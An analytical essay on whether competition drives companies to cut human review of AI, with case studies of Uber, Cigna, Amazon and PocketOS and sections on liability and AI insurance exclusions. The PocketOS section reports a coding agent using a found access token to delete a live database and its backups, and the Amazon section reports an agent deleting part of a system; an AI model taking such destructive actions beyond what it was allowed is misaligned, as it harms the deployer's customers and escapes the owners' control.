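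Comparing large and small companies also doesn't show whether competition leads them to cut human review. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports that in June, 70% of VentureBeat's respondents at companies with at least 2,500 employees allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, compared with 64% at smaller companies. The airline evidence would suggest the reverse, with smaller companies under more strain and quicker to cut. But the six-point difference could easily be chance in a sample of 157, and a large company may face fierce competition while a small one has no local rivals.

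Personal habits may explain part of what looks like company policy. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. Some of the variation between developers could come from differences between their employers, including how much competition those employers face. The analysis didn't separate the two, so it doesn't show whether developers give agents more freedom because they are careless or because their company is trying to catch up with a rival.

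## Failures after review was cut or thinned, and whether competition was the cause

Surveys rarely show why a company checks its AI less, but the reasons sometimes come out after a serious failure, when investigators interview staff, journalists obtain internal documents, and lawsuits force companies to explain themselves. Five cases have left enough public evidence to examine: a death during Uber's tests of self-driving cars, mass refusals of medical claims at the insurer Cigna, two episodes of outages at Amazon, and a deleted database at PocketOS, a small software company. Only Uber clearly removed a person who had been checking the AI. In the other cases, it is often uncertain whether the company cut review at all, let alone whether it did so because of competition.

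### Uber's second operator

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was both the developer and the deployer of the system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that both the software and the operator had failed (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. When it predicted an imminent crash, its design left the emergency to the operator. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive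 operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to note anything unusual the car did. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, who used a simpler tablet for the notes. The second person's main job had been taking notes, but the NTSB also counted the role as a safety check, because a passenger can spot a hazard and remind the driver to watch the road. The operator probably would not have streamed a show for the whole trip with a colleague beside her.

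Uber also did little to make sure the remaining operator was paying attention. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched footage of the operator in the crash. She had covered the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had earned a bonus for her work in late 2017. Uber had removed an automated check as well as a human one, by switching off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash.

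Uber gave several reasons for using one operator. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars and that the tablet had made note-taking easy enough for one person. Two months before the crash, an Uber executive said the cars had improved enough for Uber to remove one of the two operators, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018).

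Uber's cars weren't doing well enough to justify using fewer people. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reported that they were struggling to reach a goal of 13 miles between human interventions. The usual test route in Tempe was 11.2 miles long, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, so even a car that met the goal would have needed help almost once a lap. Not every intervention prevents a crash, but under the decision rule, an error rate that high is a strong reason to keep reviewers.

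A fair amount of indirect evidence suggests that competition mattered. Uber's cars needed human help far more often than those of Waymo and General Motors. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) describes a company that had huge losses, hoped to stop paying drivers, planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some employees had raised safety concerns about the cut to one operator. Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car* reports that Uber aimed to remove its safety drivers on the same timeline as its competitors, but only once the cars had proved safe.

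None of this shows that Uber dropped the second operator because of its rivals. The NTSB blamed the distracted operator and an inadequate safety culture, and didn't list competition as a cause. Uber had already begun using single operators when Waymo announced in November 2017 that it would soon carry passengers without a human backup. Uber also had no established self-driving business for a rival to take, so any competitive pressure came through investors and launch dates rather than customers leaving for a cheaper service. With one person per car, the same staff could run twice as many cars and gather data sooner, which would appeal to a company that was behind.

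Waymo was competing with Uber to develop self-driving cars, and by the time of the crash it had removed more human review than Uber. It was testing cars in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, but its software needed help much less often than Uber's. Competition may explain why both companies hurried, but not why Uber reduced its review while its system was still failing so often.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When tests resumed in December 2018, each car again had two people, plus a camera that alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The correction was thorough, but customers had little to do with it, because the woman who died was not a customer and Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before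 the crash.

### Cigna's batch denials

ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

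PxDx is much simpler than the AI that most companies now deploy, and Cigna (2025) denied in a court filing that it is an "algorithm" at all. Either way, the question is whether a doctor who signs software's refusals is really reviewing them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, Cigna states that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a refusal, and that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

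Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without looking at them, because a proper refusal required review by a nurse and then a doctor, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Its mistakes therefore mostly favoured patients, until PxDx made refusals cheap enough that mistakes could favour Cigna.

Cigna estimated that adding a test of the nervous system to the list would lead it to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. This would save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing all those refusals would cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna would save. Refusing the claims was profitable with a doctor's signature that cost almost nothing. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the signature was useful to Cigna even if the doctor changed nothing.

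Patients had to pay when Cigna wrongly refused a claim. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, even though the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor overruled both decisions. Van Terheyden is a doctor himself and kept appealing, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. Muney says the system found claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If he is right about nearly all of them, reading the files would have changed little.

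The financial motive is clear. Muney said PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". Evidence of competitive pressure is much weaker. Insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems existed across the industry, and Muney said he had built one at UnitedHealthcare before he joined Cigna in 2010. Cigna may have felt it had to match its rivals' costs. But if PxDx raised Cigna's profits, as Muney believes, competition didn't force Cigna to pass all the savings on to customers. Some of those customers are employers who pay for their staff's care, and they may have welcomed lower bills.

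The case counts against the view that markets reward careful companies, at least for small medical claims. Cigna acknowledged in its presentation on the nerve test that refusals would create "a negative customer experience", but it added the test anyway in return for $2.4 million a year, or about 13 cents for each of the 18 million people in its plans. A former official said that some executives had wondered whether the process was legal and that Cigna's lawyers approved it, so inattention isn't a good explanation.

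Patients sued Cigna in 2023. A judge dismissed their main claim in 2025 but let others go ahead, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to judge medical need (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients. Cigna still defends the process. The plaintiffs want to know why the company adopted PxDx, so better evidence about its motive may come out.

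### Amazon's outages

Amazon disputes a Financial Times report, summarised by Tech Brew (2026), that its coding agent, Kiro, caused several outages at AWS, the company's cloud-computing business. One outage, in December 2025, reportedly began after Kiro deleted and recreated part of the system it was working on, and lasted 13 hours. AWS issued what GeekWire called an unusual public rebuttal, and Amazon blamed people rather than the AI.

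Then, in March 2026, Amazon's online store went down. More than 22,000 users reported problems, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which republishes another Financial Times story, quotes a briefing note for a meeting about a series of such incidents. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of AI that didn't yet have fully established safeguards. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

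Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the reports of new approval rules were false. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for the meeting, and the reference to AI-assisted changes in the first had been deleted from the second. Whoever deleted it could have been correcting a mistake or hiding something embarrassing. Amazon both makes and uses AI coding tools, so it has a reason to defend them.

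If Amazon's account is right, the shop case did include human review. An engineer decided whether to apply the AI's advice to the live system, had the authority to ignore it, and followed it. A second engineer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Amazon also said its systems let the error spread further than they should have, so tighter limits on what one mistake could affect might have helped more than another approval.

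It is also unknown whether Amazon had cut review before either episode. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, notes that Amazon had laid off thousands of workers in late 2025 and another 16,000 people in January 2026, while planning to raise its capital spending from $131 billion to $200 billion. Nothing links the people who left to the review of these changes, though the timing is suggestive. A consultant quoted by Rogelberg describes a more plausible way for review to get thinner. AI tools let engineers produce more code faster, which can disrupt the way a company checks it. Review would then get thinner even if Amazon kept every reviewer. Amazon had been pushing its engineers to use these tools, perhaps because it feared falling behind or hoped to save money.

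Amazon's quick response gives some support to the view that markets correct such mistakes. An online shop loses sales when it can't take orders, and Amazon discussed the outages within days. According to the Financial Times, it responded with more human review. Amazon says it fixed the problem and updated its guidance for engineers, but added no new approvals.

### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers could not operate without the software. The previous July, Nolan (2025) had reported a similar accident, in which a coding tool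 from the company Replit wiped a database.

The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that its system treated the command like any other with a valid token. Crane hadn't known that the token could delete live data. He had given the agent written safety rules, and Information Age quotes him as saying that his setup was exactly what the vendors recommend.

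Nothing suggests that PocketOS ever employed someone to approve such commands and then stopped. Crane's account also gives no evidence that competition was the reason it had no reviewer, though perhaps a small company with fierce competitors can't afford to have an engineer watch an agent all day. He blames his suppliers, describing "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it". If he is right, the competition that mattered was between the companies selling the tools, and PocketOS trusted safeguards that they had oversold. Crane has an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but he raises a possibility that the four views mostly leave out: a deployer can misjudge how much review it needs because of what its suppliers tell it.

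A person asked to approve the command might have stopped it, but might also have approved it, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. A delay would have been more reliable. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used a connection that deleted data immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both. The case is good evidence for spending money on making errors reversible rather than on reviewers, though reversibility works here because the owner of a missing database notices within minutes.

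### Which explanation fits best

The evidence supports a different explanation in almost every case.

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Hurry to launch, combined with poor supervision of operators | Uber said that the tablet made one operator enough |
| Cigna | Saving money on small claims | Similar systems at rivals may have added pressure |
| Amazon's shop | An engineer trusted bad advice from an AI tool | The briefing note described a wider pattern |
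| AWS | Unknown | Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause |
| PocketOS | Nobody realised what the agent could delete | Most of the account comes from the founder |

There is no evidence that any of these companies cut review after losing customers to a cheaper rival. Uber comes closest to a case of competitive pressure, since it trailed its competitors and needed investors' confidence. These failures don't prove that price competition drives out careful companies, but they don't refute it either, because a company that cut review to match a rival's lower costs would have little reason to write that down.

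If any of these failures came from a reasonable cut in review and bad luck, it was the one at PocketOS, because Crane had taken precautions and the agent happened to have a valid token within reach. At Uber, one attentive operator might have been enough with a better system, but pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks were a known risk that Uber trained its staff for. The purpose of Cigna's system was to refuse those claims, so the refusals weren't bad luck.

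The corrections depended heavily on who could see the harm. A dead pedestrian, a broken shop and a missing database were obvious, and the companies changed something within days or months. PxDx, by contrast, had been running for more than ten years when journalists obtained the internal documents. Uber's case also shows that a company can react even when the victim isn't a customer, if the harm is severe enough to bring in the police, federal investigators and the press.

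### Why a set of failures can't give a rate

Cases like these don't show how dangerous it is to cut review. To know that, we would have to divide the number of failures by the number of companies that cut review, and nobody has counted either. A company that stops checking refunds under $100 and suffers no harm has no reason to announce it, and no journalist would write about it if it did, so the news could look the same whether such failures are common or rare.

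| | Cutting review is fairly safe | Cutting review is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that cut review | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share with a serious failure | 1% | 10% |
| Serious failures | 100 | 10 |
| Share of failures that become public | 5% | 50% |
| Failures in the news | 5 | 5 |

The risk is ten times as high in the second world, but a newspaper reader would see five failures in both. Even the true failure rate after a cut wouldn't be enough to show the cut's effect, because companies that keep their reviewers have failures too. Morris reports that Uber's cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, when Uber's practice was still to put two people in each car. Measuring the effect requires comparing how often things go wrong after a cut with how often they would have gone wrong without it.

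The same problem affects the evidence about motives. After a death, investigators and reporters look for signs of haste and find anxious employees and ambitious launch dates. Many companies that kept their reviewers probably had those too, but nobody interviewed their staff. To learn whether competition causes cuts, we would need to know how often companies under similar pressure kept their review intact.

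Public failures are also a biased sample of what happens when companies cut review. They leave out successful cuts, which makes cutting review look more dangerous than it is, and most hidden harms, such as wrongly refused claims, which makes it look safer. Companies usually can't ignore the failures that become public, so these cases make companies seem quicker to correct their mistakes than they are.

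## Whether liability and insurance make companies keep human review

In the claims example, the company would start reviewing if it had to pay about $134 of the $600 that each missed error costs other people, and a court could make it pay that much. A careless company can't undercut a careful one for long if it has to pay for all the harm it causes, so liability could greatly weaken the pressure to cut review. But a company may cut review anyway if it expects an insurer to pay or would go bankrupt before paying.

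### Who pays when the AI is wrong

In Britain, the United States and other common-law countries, people harmed by a careless company usually sue for negligence. They have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their loss. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm times its probability. This is nearly society's version of the decision rule. By this test the claims company is negligent, because it skipped a $4 review that would have prevented $9.60 of expected losses.

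Courts rarely have such precise numbers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ada Lovelace Institute research which found that British claimants must prove negligence against a standard of care that isn't yet settled for AI. Courts also consider what similar companies do. Common practice isn't decisive, but a company will find it easier to argue that it acted reasonably if most of its rivals have stopped human review too. Competition that reduces human review could therefore also lower the legal standard. Negligence law also often doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses, such as missed wages.

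In the best-known ruling against a deployer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger only about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer, but the tribunal disagreed and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't require the airline to have people check the chatbot's answers. If an airline had a million chats a year and could check each for C$1, checking them all would cost as much as about 1,230 such awards.

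Most people who lose a few hundred dollars never sue. Suppose one in 20 of the people harmed in the claims example recovered their full $600. The company's average loss per missed error would rise from $200 to $230. Review would then save the company $2.76 per case, which is still less than the $4 that review costs. More than a fifth of the people harmed would have to recover their losses before review saved the company more than it cost.

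Lawsuits that combine many people's claims could get closer to that share. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant says that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that nobody read the application. Workday is the supplier of the software and the employers are the deployers, although CSIS calls Workday a deployer. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that he could sue Workday as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 provisionally let him pursue the age claims on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If the claim succeeds, suppliers will have more reason to test their products, but employers could still be liable, because applicants can sue them under the same laws.

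When a deployer has to pay, it often can't recover the money from its supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid it over the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other large developers have similar terms. A company that paid $30,000 for a model in that period and owed $500,000 for the model's errors could recover at most $30,000. The main exception is intellectual property, where several developers protect their business customers. These contracts encourage review in one way, because the company deciding how much to check also bears the loss. But they give the developer less reason to make its model reliable, and small deployers have little power to negotiate better terms.

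The EU is moving some of this liability back to suppliers. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products and applies to those put on the market after December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury, damaged property or lost data won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive mostly doesn't apply to deployers unless they substantially modify the product, and it doesn't cover a wrongly refused loan or job. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the new directive keeps the limitations that made the 1985 version largely ineffective. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault against deployers too, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

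A deployer can also accept more liability than the law requires, to convince customers that its review is real. Bauer's model suggests this could work because promising to pay for errors costs less for a company whose staff can still catch them. But if a customer can prove fault only half the time, the agreed payment must be twice the loss to compensate them fully, and common-law courts may refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a penalty. Bauer suggests that companies in this position keep better logs so that customers can prove what went wrong.

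### Companies that can't afford to pay

A company can't pay more than it has, even if it has promised to or a court orders it to. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care, because bankruptcy caps what it can lose.

Suppose two companies each handle 10,000 cases a year, with AI errors in 2% of them. One error in a thousand causes $800,000 of harm, which the law makes the company pay in full, and the rest are harmless. Without review, each company would have one harmful error every five years on average. Review costs $40,000 a year and catches 60% of errors.

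| Per year | Company with $2 million | Company with $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payments without review | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected payments with review | $64,000 | $16,000 |
| Saved by review | $96,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost of review | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Only the larger company keeps human review, although both companies' errors do the same harm. A company needs about $333,000 before review pays for itself.

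The threshold is lower under negligence law, because a company that reviews properly owes nothing even if an error gets through. Review then saves the smaller company the full $40,000 it would otherwise expect to pay, so $200,000 is just enough. This works only if a court can tell real review from nominal review, years later and often from the company's own records.

Shavell also argued that companies with few assets buy too little insurance. The smaller company would pay $40,000 for review and at least $64,000 for full insurance, but it can expect to lose only $40,000 if it does neither. Doing both therefore costs it at least $6.40 more per case, so a rival that does neither could easily undercut it.

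But review is worth its cost if the company is required to have insurance, by law or by its customers, and the insurer can see whether it keeps human review. The insurer has to charge at least $160,000 without review and $64,000 with it, so a $40,000 review saves $96,000 in premiums. Insurance can therefore make a small company as careful as a large one, which liability alone can't do. According to CSIS, business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they are insured.

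### How insurance changes the saving from skipping review

Insurance can also create moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. In the claims example, suppose an insurer covers the company's $200 loss per missed error and charges the same premium whether or not the company reviews. The table ignores the insurer's own costs and profit.

| Arrangement | Cost per case with review | Cost per case without review | Cheaper for the company |
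|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5.60 | $4.00 | Skipping, by $1.60 |
| Insurance, same premium either way | $8.00 | $4.00 | Skipping, by $4.00 |
| Insurance, premium reflects review | $5.60 | $4.00 | Skipping, by $1.60 |
| Company owes the full $800, no insurance | $10.40 | $16.00 | Reviewing, by $5.60 |
| Company owes the full $800, insurance with the same premium either way | $20.00 | $16.00 | Skipping, by $4.00 |

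Insurance whose premium doesn't depend on review makes skipping review more than twice as profitable. It can also cancel the effect of a strict liability law, as the last row shows. If the premium reflected how much review the company did, the company would again come out $5.60 ahead by reviewing. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, could partly restore the incentive to review. If the company owed the full $800 for each missed error, it would review once the deductible reached about $334.

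But basing premiums on review doesn't make the company review when it owes only $200, because the insurer doesn't pay the other $600 either and has no financial reason to prevent a loss that nobody can claim for. At best, insurance passes on whatever incentive the courts have created, and for companies with few assets it can restore an incentive that bankruptcy would have removed.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that cover makes companies less careful, while insurers' pricing, inspections and conditions make them more careful, so the result depends on which effect is larger. It cites research on American car insurance that found strong evidence of the first effect, known as moral hazard. Real policies are less extreme than the table's second row, because they seldom pay for lost customers and often exclude fines.

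Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, and their premiums didn't account for it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which said in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks. In a survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, also cited by CSIS, respondents said that insurers collect little information on how their customers use AI. Without that information, an insurer can hardly offer a discount to customers who have people check the AI's output.

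### The exclusions of 2026

An AI exclusion is a clause that removes cover for losses connected with AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard wording for much of American business insurance, has offered three of them since January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use them.

| Form | Type of policy | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
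| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. (Big “I” is a trade association of insurance agents, and Verisk is ISO's parent company.) According to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, an insurer could refuse a builder's claim over an accident if an estimate made with AI contributed to it, even if the builder used AI for nothing else on the job.

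These forms don't apply to many of the decisions where human review matters most. General liability insurance mainly covers physical harm and wrongs such as defamation, so it wouldn't normally pay for a wrongly refused loan in the first place. A claim that a hiring tool discriminated would more likely fall under employment practices insurance, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* explains.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a mere allegation that AI was involved could trigger it. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for insurance customers, quotes a definition of AI that seems to cover any system that infers how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Many companies have used such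 software for years. The exclusion also applies to a company's own policies and procedures on AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), so the insurer might not pay if a customer sued the company over inadequate review. Courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, and according to Policyholder Pulse, they will probably resist a reading that would leave the policy covering almost nothing.

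Nobody seems to know how many policies contain AI exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed them with state regulators in 2026. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 filing records by July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. An article by Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cites the second figure, but that figure is a count of state-level filings, not policies. One insurer can make dozens of filings by submitting several forms in many states. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports an earlier count in which seven insurers made over 60% of AI filings, and notes that an insurer may file a form just to have it available. AIG has filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. The Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance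 Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

More exclusions are probably coming. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting one for AI agents. But some insurers are adding coverage for AI, particularly in cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that leading cyber insurers now expressly cover breaches caused by AI, though often only up to a low limit.

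CSIS illustrates the retreat with a grid from the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which sets 14 AI risks against eight types of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The grid makes the gap look larger than it is. For example, a claim about a biased hiring tool belongs under one type of policy, and most of the others would not cover hiring bias even without AI.

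### Whether losing cover makes companies more careful

Exclusions plausibly increase review. In the example, a company with silent cover saves $4 per case by skipping review. Without that cover it saves only $1.60, but it still skips review. If its own loss were $400 per missed error instead of $200, review would prevent $4.80 in losses per case, more than the $4 it costs, so losing cover would make the company start reviewing.

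This works only if the company knows that it has lost its cover. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most clients of insurance brokers haven't checked. A company that wrongly believes it is insured has the same incentive to skip review as one that is insured. It will find out when the insurer refuses its first large claim, too late for the people harmed and possibly for the company.

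Exclusions also apply whether or not staff review the AI's work. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes a building that fails because of an error in an AI-assisted drawing. Even if staff had reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. Review still makes such a failure less likely, but it doesn't restore the company's cover. The company could regain cover by not using AI, or perhaps by not disclosing that it does, which would make AI errors harder for everyone to trace.

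The effect on a small company depends on how much harm an error can cause. If the worst likely error is an $800 refund, even a small retailer can pay for its mistakes, so losing its insurance should make it more careful. If an error can cause $800,000 of harm, a company with only $200,000 still won't find a $40,000 review worthwhile, and the person harmed will recover at most a quarter of the loss. An insurer could make review worthwhile for that company by charging more for cover without it, but not if the insurer excludes AI. Rosanes reports that small contractors can't yet buy a replacement policy from an insurer with a standard state license.

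CSIS expects insurance exclusions to slow the use of AI altogether, because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as forbidden. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. That shows concern about mistakes, though not necessarily about insurance. A company that gives up a risky use of AI also has less to review. Giving it up may be the most sensible response for a small firm that can't afford reviewers or lawsuits.

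There is almost no evidence yet to settle this. The ISO forms are less than a year old, and most companies will have renewed their policies at most once since the forms came out. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". For now, exclusions seem most likely to increase review at companies that have assets to lose, read their policies and face lawsuits over their errors.

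### What insurers ask for in return for cover

Affirmative AI cover expressly insures losses caused by AI, usually on stated conditions. Insurers could use this cover to reward human review directly, but most seem to focus more on the AI than on the people checking it.

| Insurer | What it offers | What it asks or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment if an AI system does worse than an agreed error rate | Agrees a performance target for each use |
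| Armilla | Up to $25 million for poor performance, false answers and similar failures | Regular assessments of the model's quality |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Up to $50 million | Certifies AI agents as well as insuring them |
| Testudo | Cover for lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | No "invasive, time-consuming audits" |

CSIS gives the limits, and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes Armilla's assessments. An insurer can learn from a test of the model how often the AI is wrong, but not what share of those errors the customer's staff will catch.

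Some insurers ask about human involvement in their customers' use of AI. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI. The website State of AI reports that the broker WTW found that underwriters generally favour human involvement in critical AI decisions, and that underwriters may make it a binding condition of the policy. This second-hand account doesn't give the condition's wording. If the condition requires only that a person be involved, nominal review would meet it.

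An insurer that discovers this after an accident might refuse to pay, which would punish the company for its nominal review but also leave the victim without compensation. It would be better for insurers to check beforehand. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask how often reviewers override the AI and how often their corrections are accepted. These figures are more useful than a written policy, but they are still ambiguous. A reviewer who overrides 1% of decisions may be working with an excellent AI or barely checking a bad one.

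Planting errors would help distinguish between those explanations. If 50 errors were planted, a team that detects 60% of errors would catch about 30, while a team that detects 5% would catch two or three. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar exercise for AI agents, introducing faults on purpose to see whether the system recovers.

The paper also criticises the usual alternative, an annual questionnaire, because customers often answer it wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and their answers are soon out of date. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells the testing and insurance that the paper recommends, but the criticism fits the evidence that British employers misjudged their own hiring systems.

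Even a generous policy may exclude the errors that reviewers are meant to catch. Trout and colleagues advise insurers not to cover failures in the underlying model, such as false answers, because one defect in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. This exclusion is sensible for insurers, but it would leave deployers paying for a common kind of AI mistake, and they could argue for years about whether the model or their own settings had caused it.

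### Insurers as safety inspectors

Insurers have long inspected their customers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers examined boilers before the company covered them and returned regularly afterwards. An explosion could cost far more than an inspection, and a factory owner who ignored the inspector risked losing cover. Boiler explosions eventually became rare, but better steel, engineering codes and state inspection laws also helped, so it is uncertain how much the insurer contributed.

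Insurers later found other ways to reward safety. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers' premiums have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. American property insurers charge less in towns where ISO gives the fire service a better score. In medicine, a project that pooled information from malpractice claims helped doctors develop safer practices, and deaths fell sharply. If insurers pooled their AI claims in the same way, they could learn which kinds of review prevent expensive errors. No single deployer has enough failures to learn this from its own records.

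Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging comparison. Insurers began selling it in the late 1990s, excluded digital losses from their ordinary policies, and built a market worth billions of dollars over about 20 years. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in a 2025 study, which CSIS discusses, that cyber insurance largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little of policyholders, and enforced those requirements unevenly. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks. Trout cites the same researchers' finding that insurers helped companies hire lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. This reduced the companies' liability but made it harder for anyone to learn from the attack.

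Companies can neglect human review more easily than they can neglect a boiler. An inspector can see rust, and a boiler that passes inspection will probably still be safe a month later. But a reviewer who does well on the day of an audit could be approving everything a month later, once the backlog has grown. An insurer would need to test review often or get continuous access to the company's logs.

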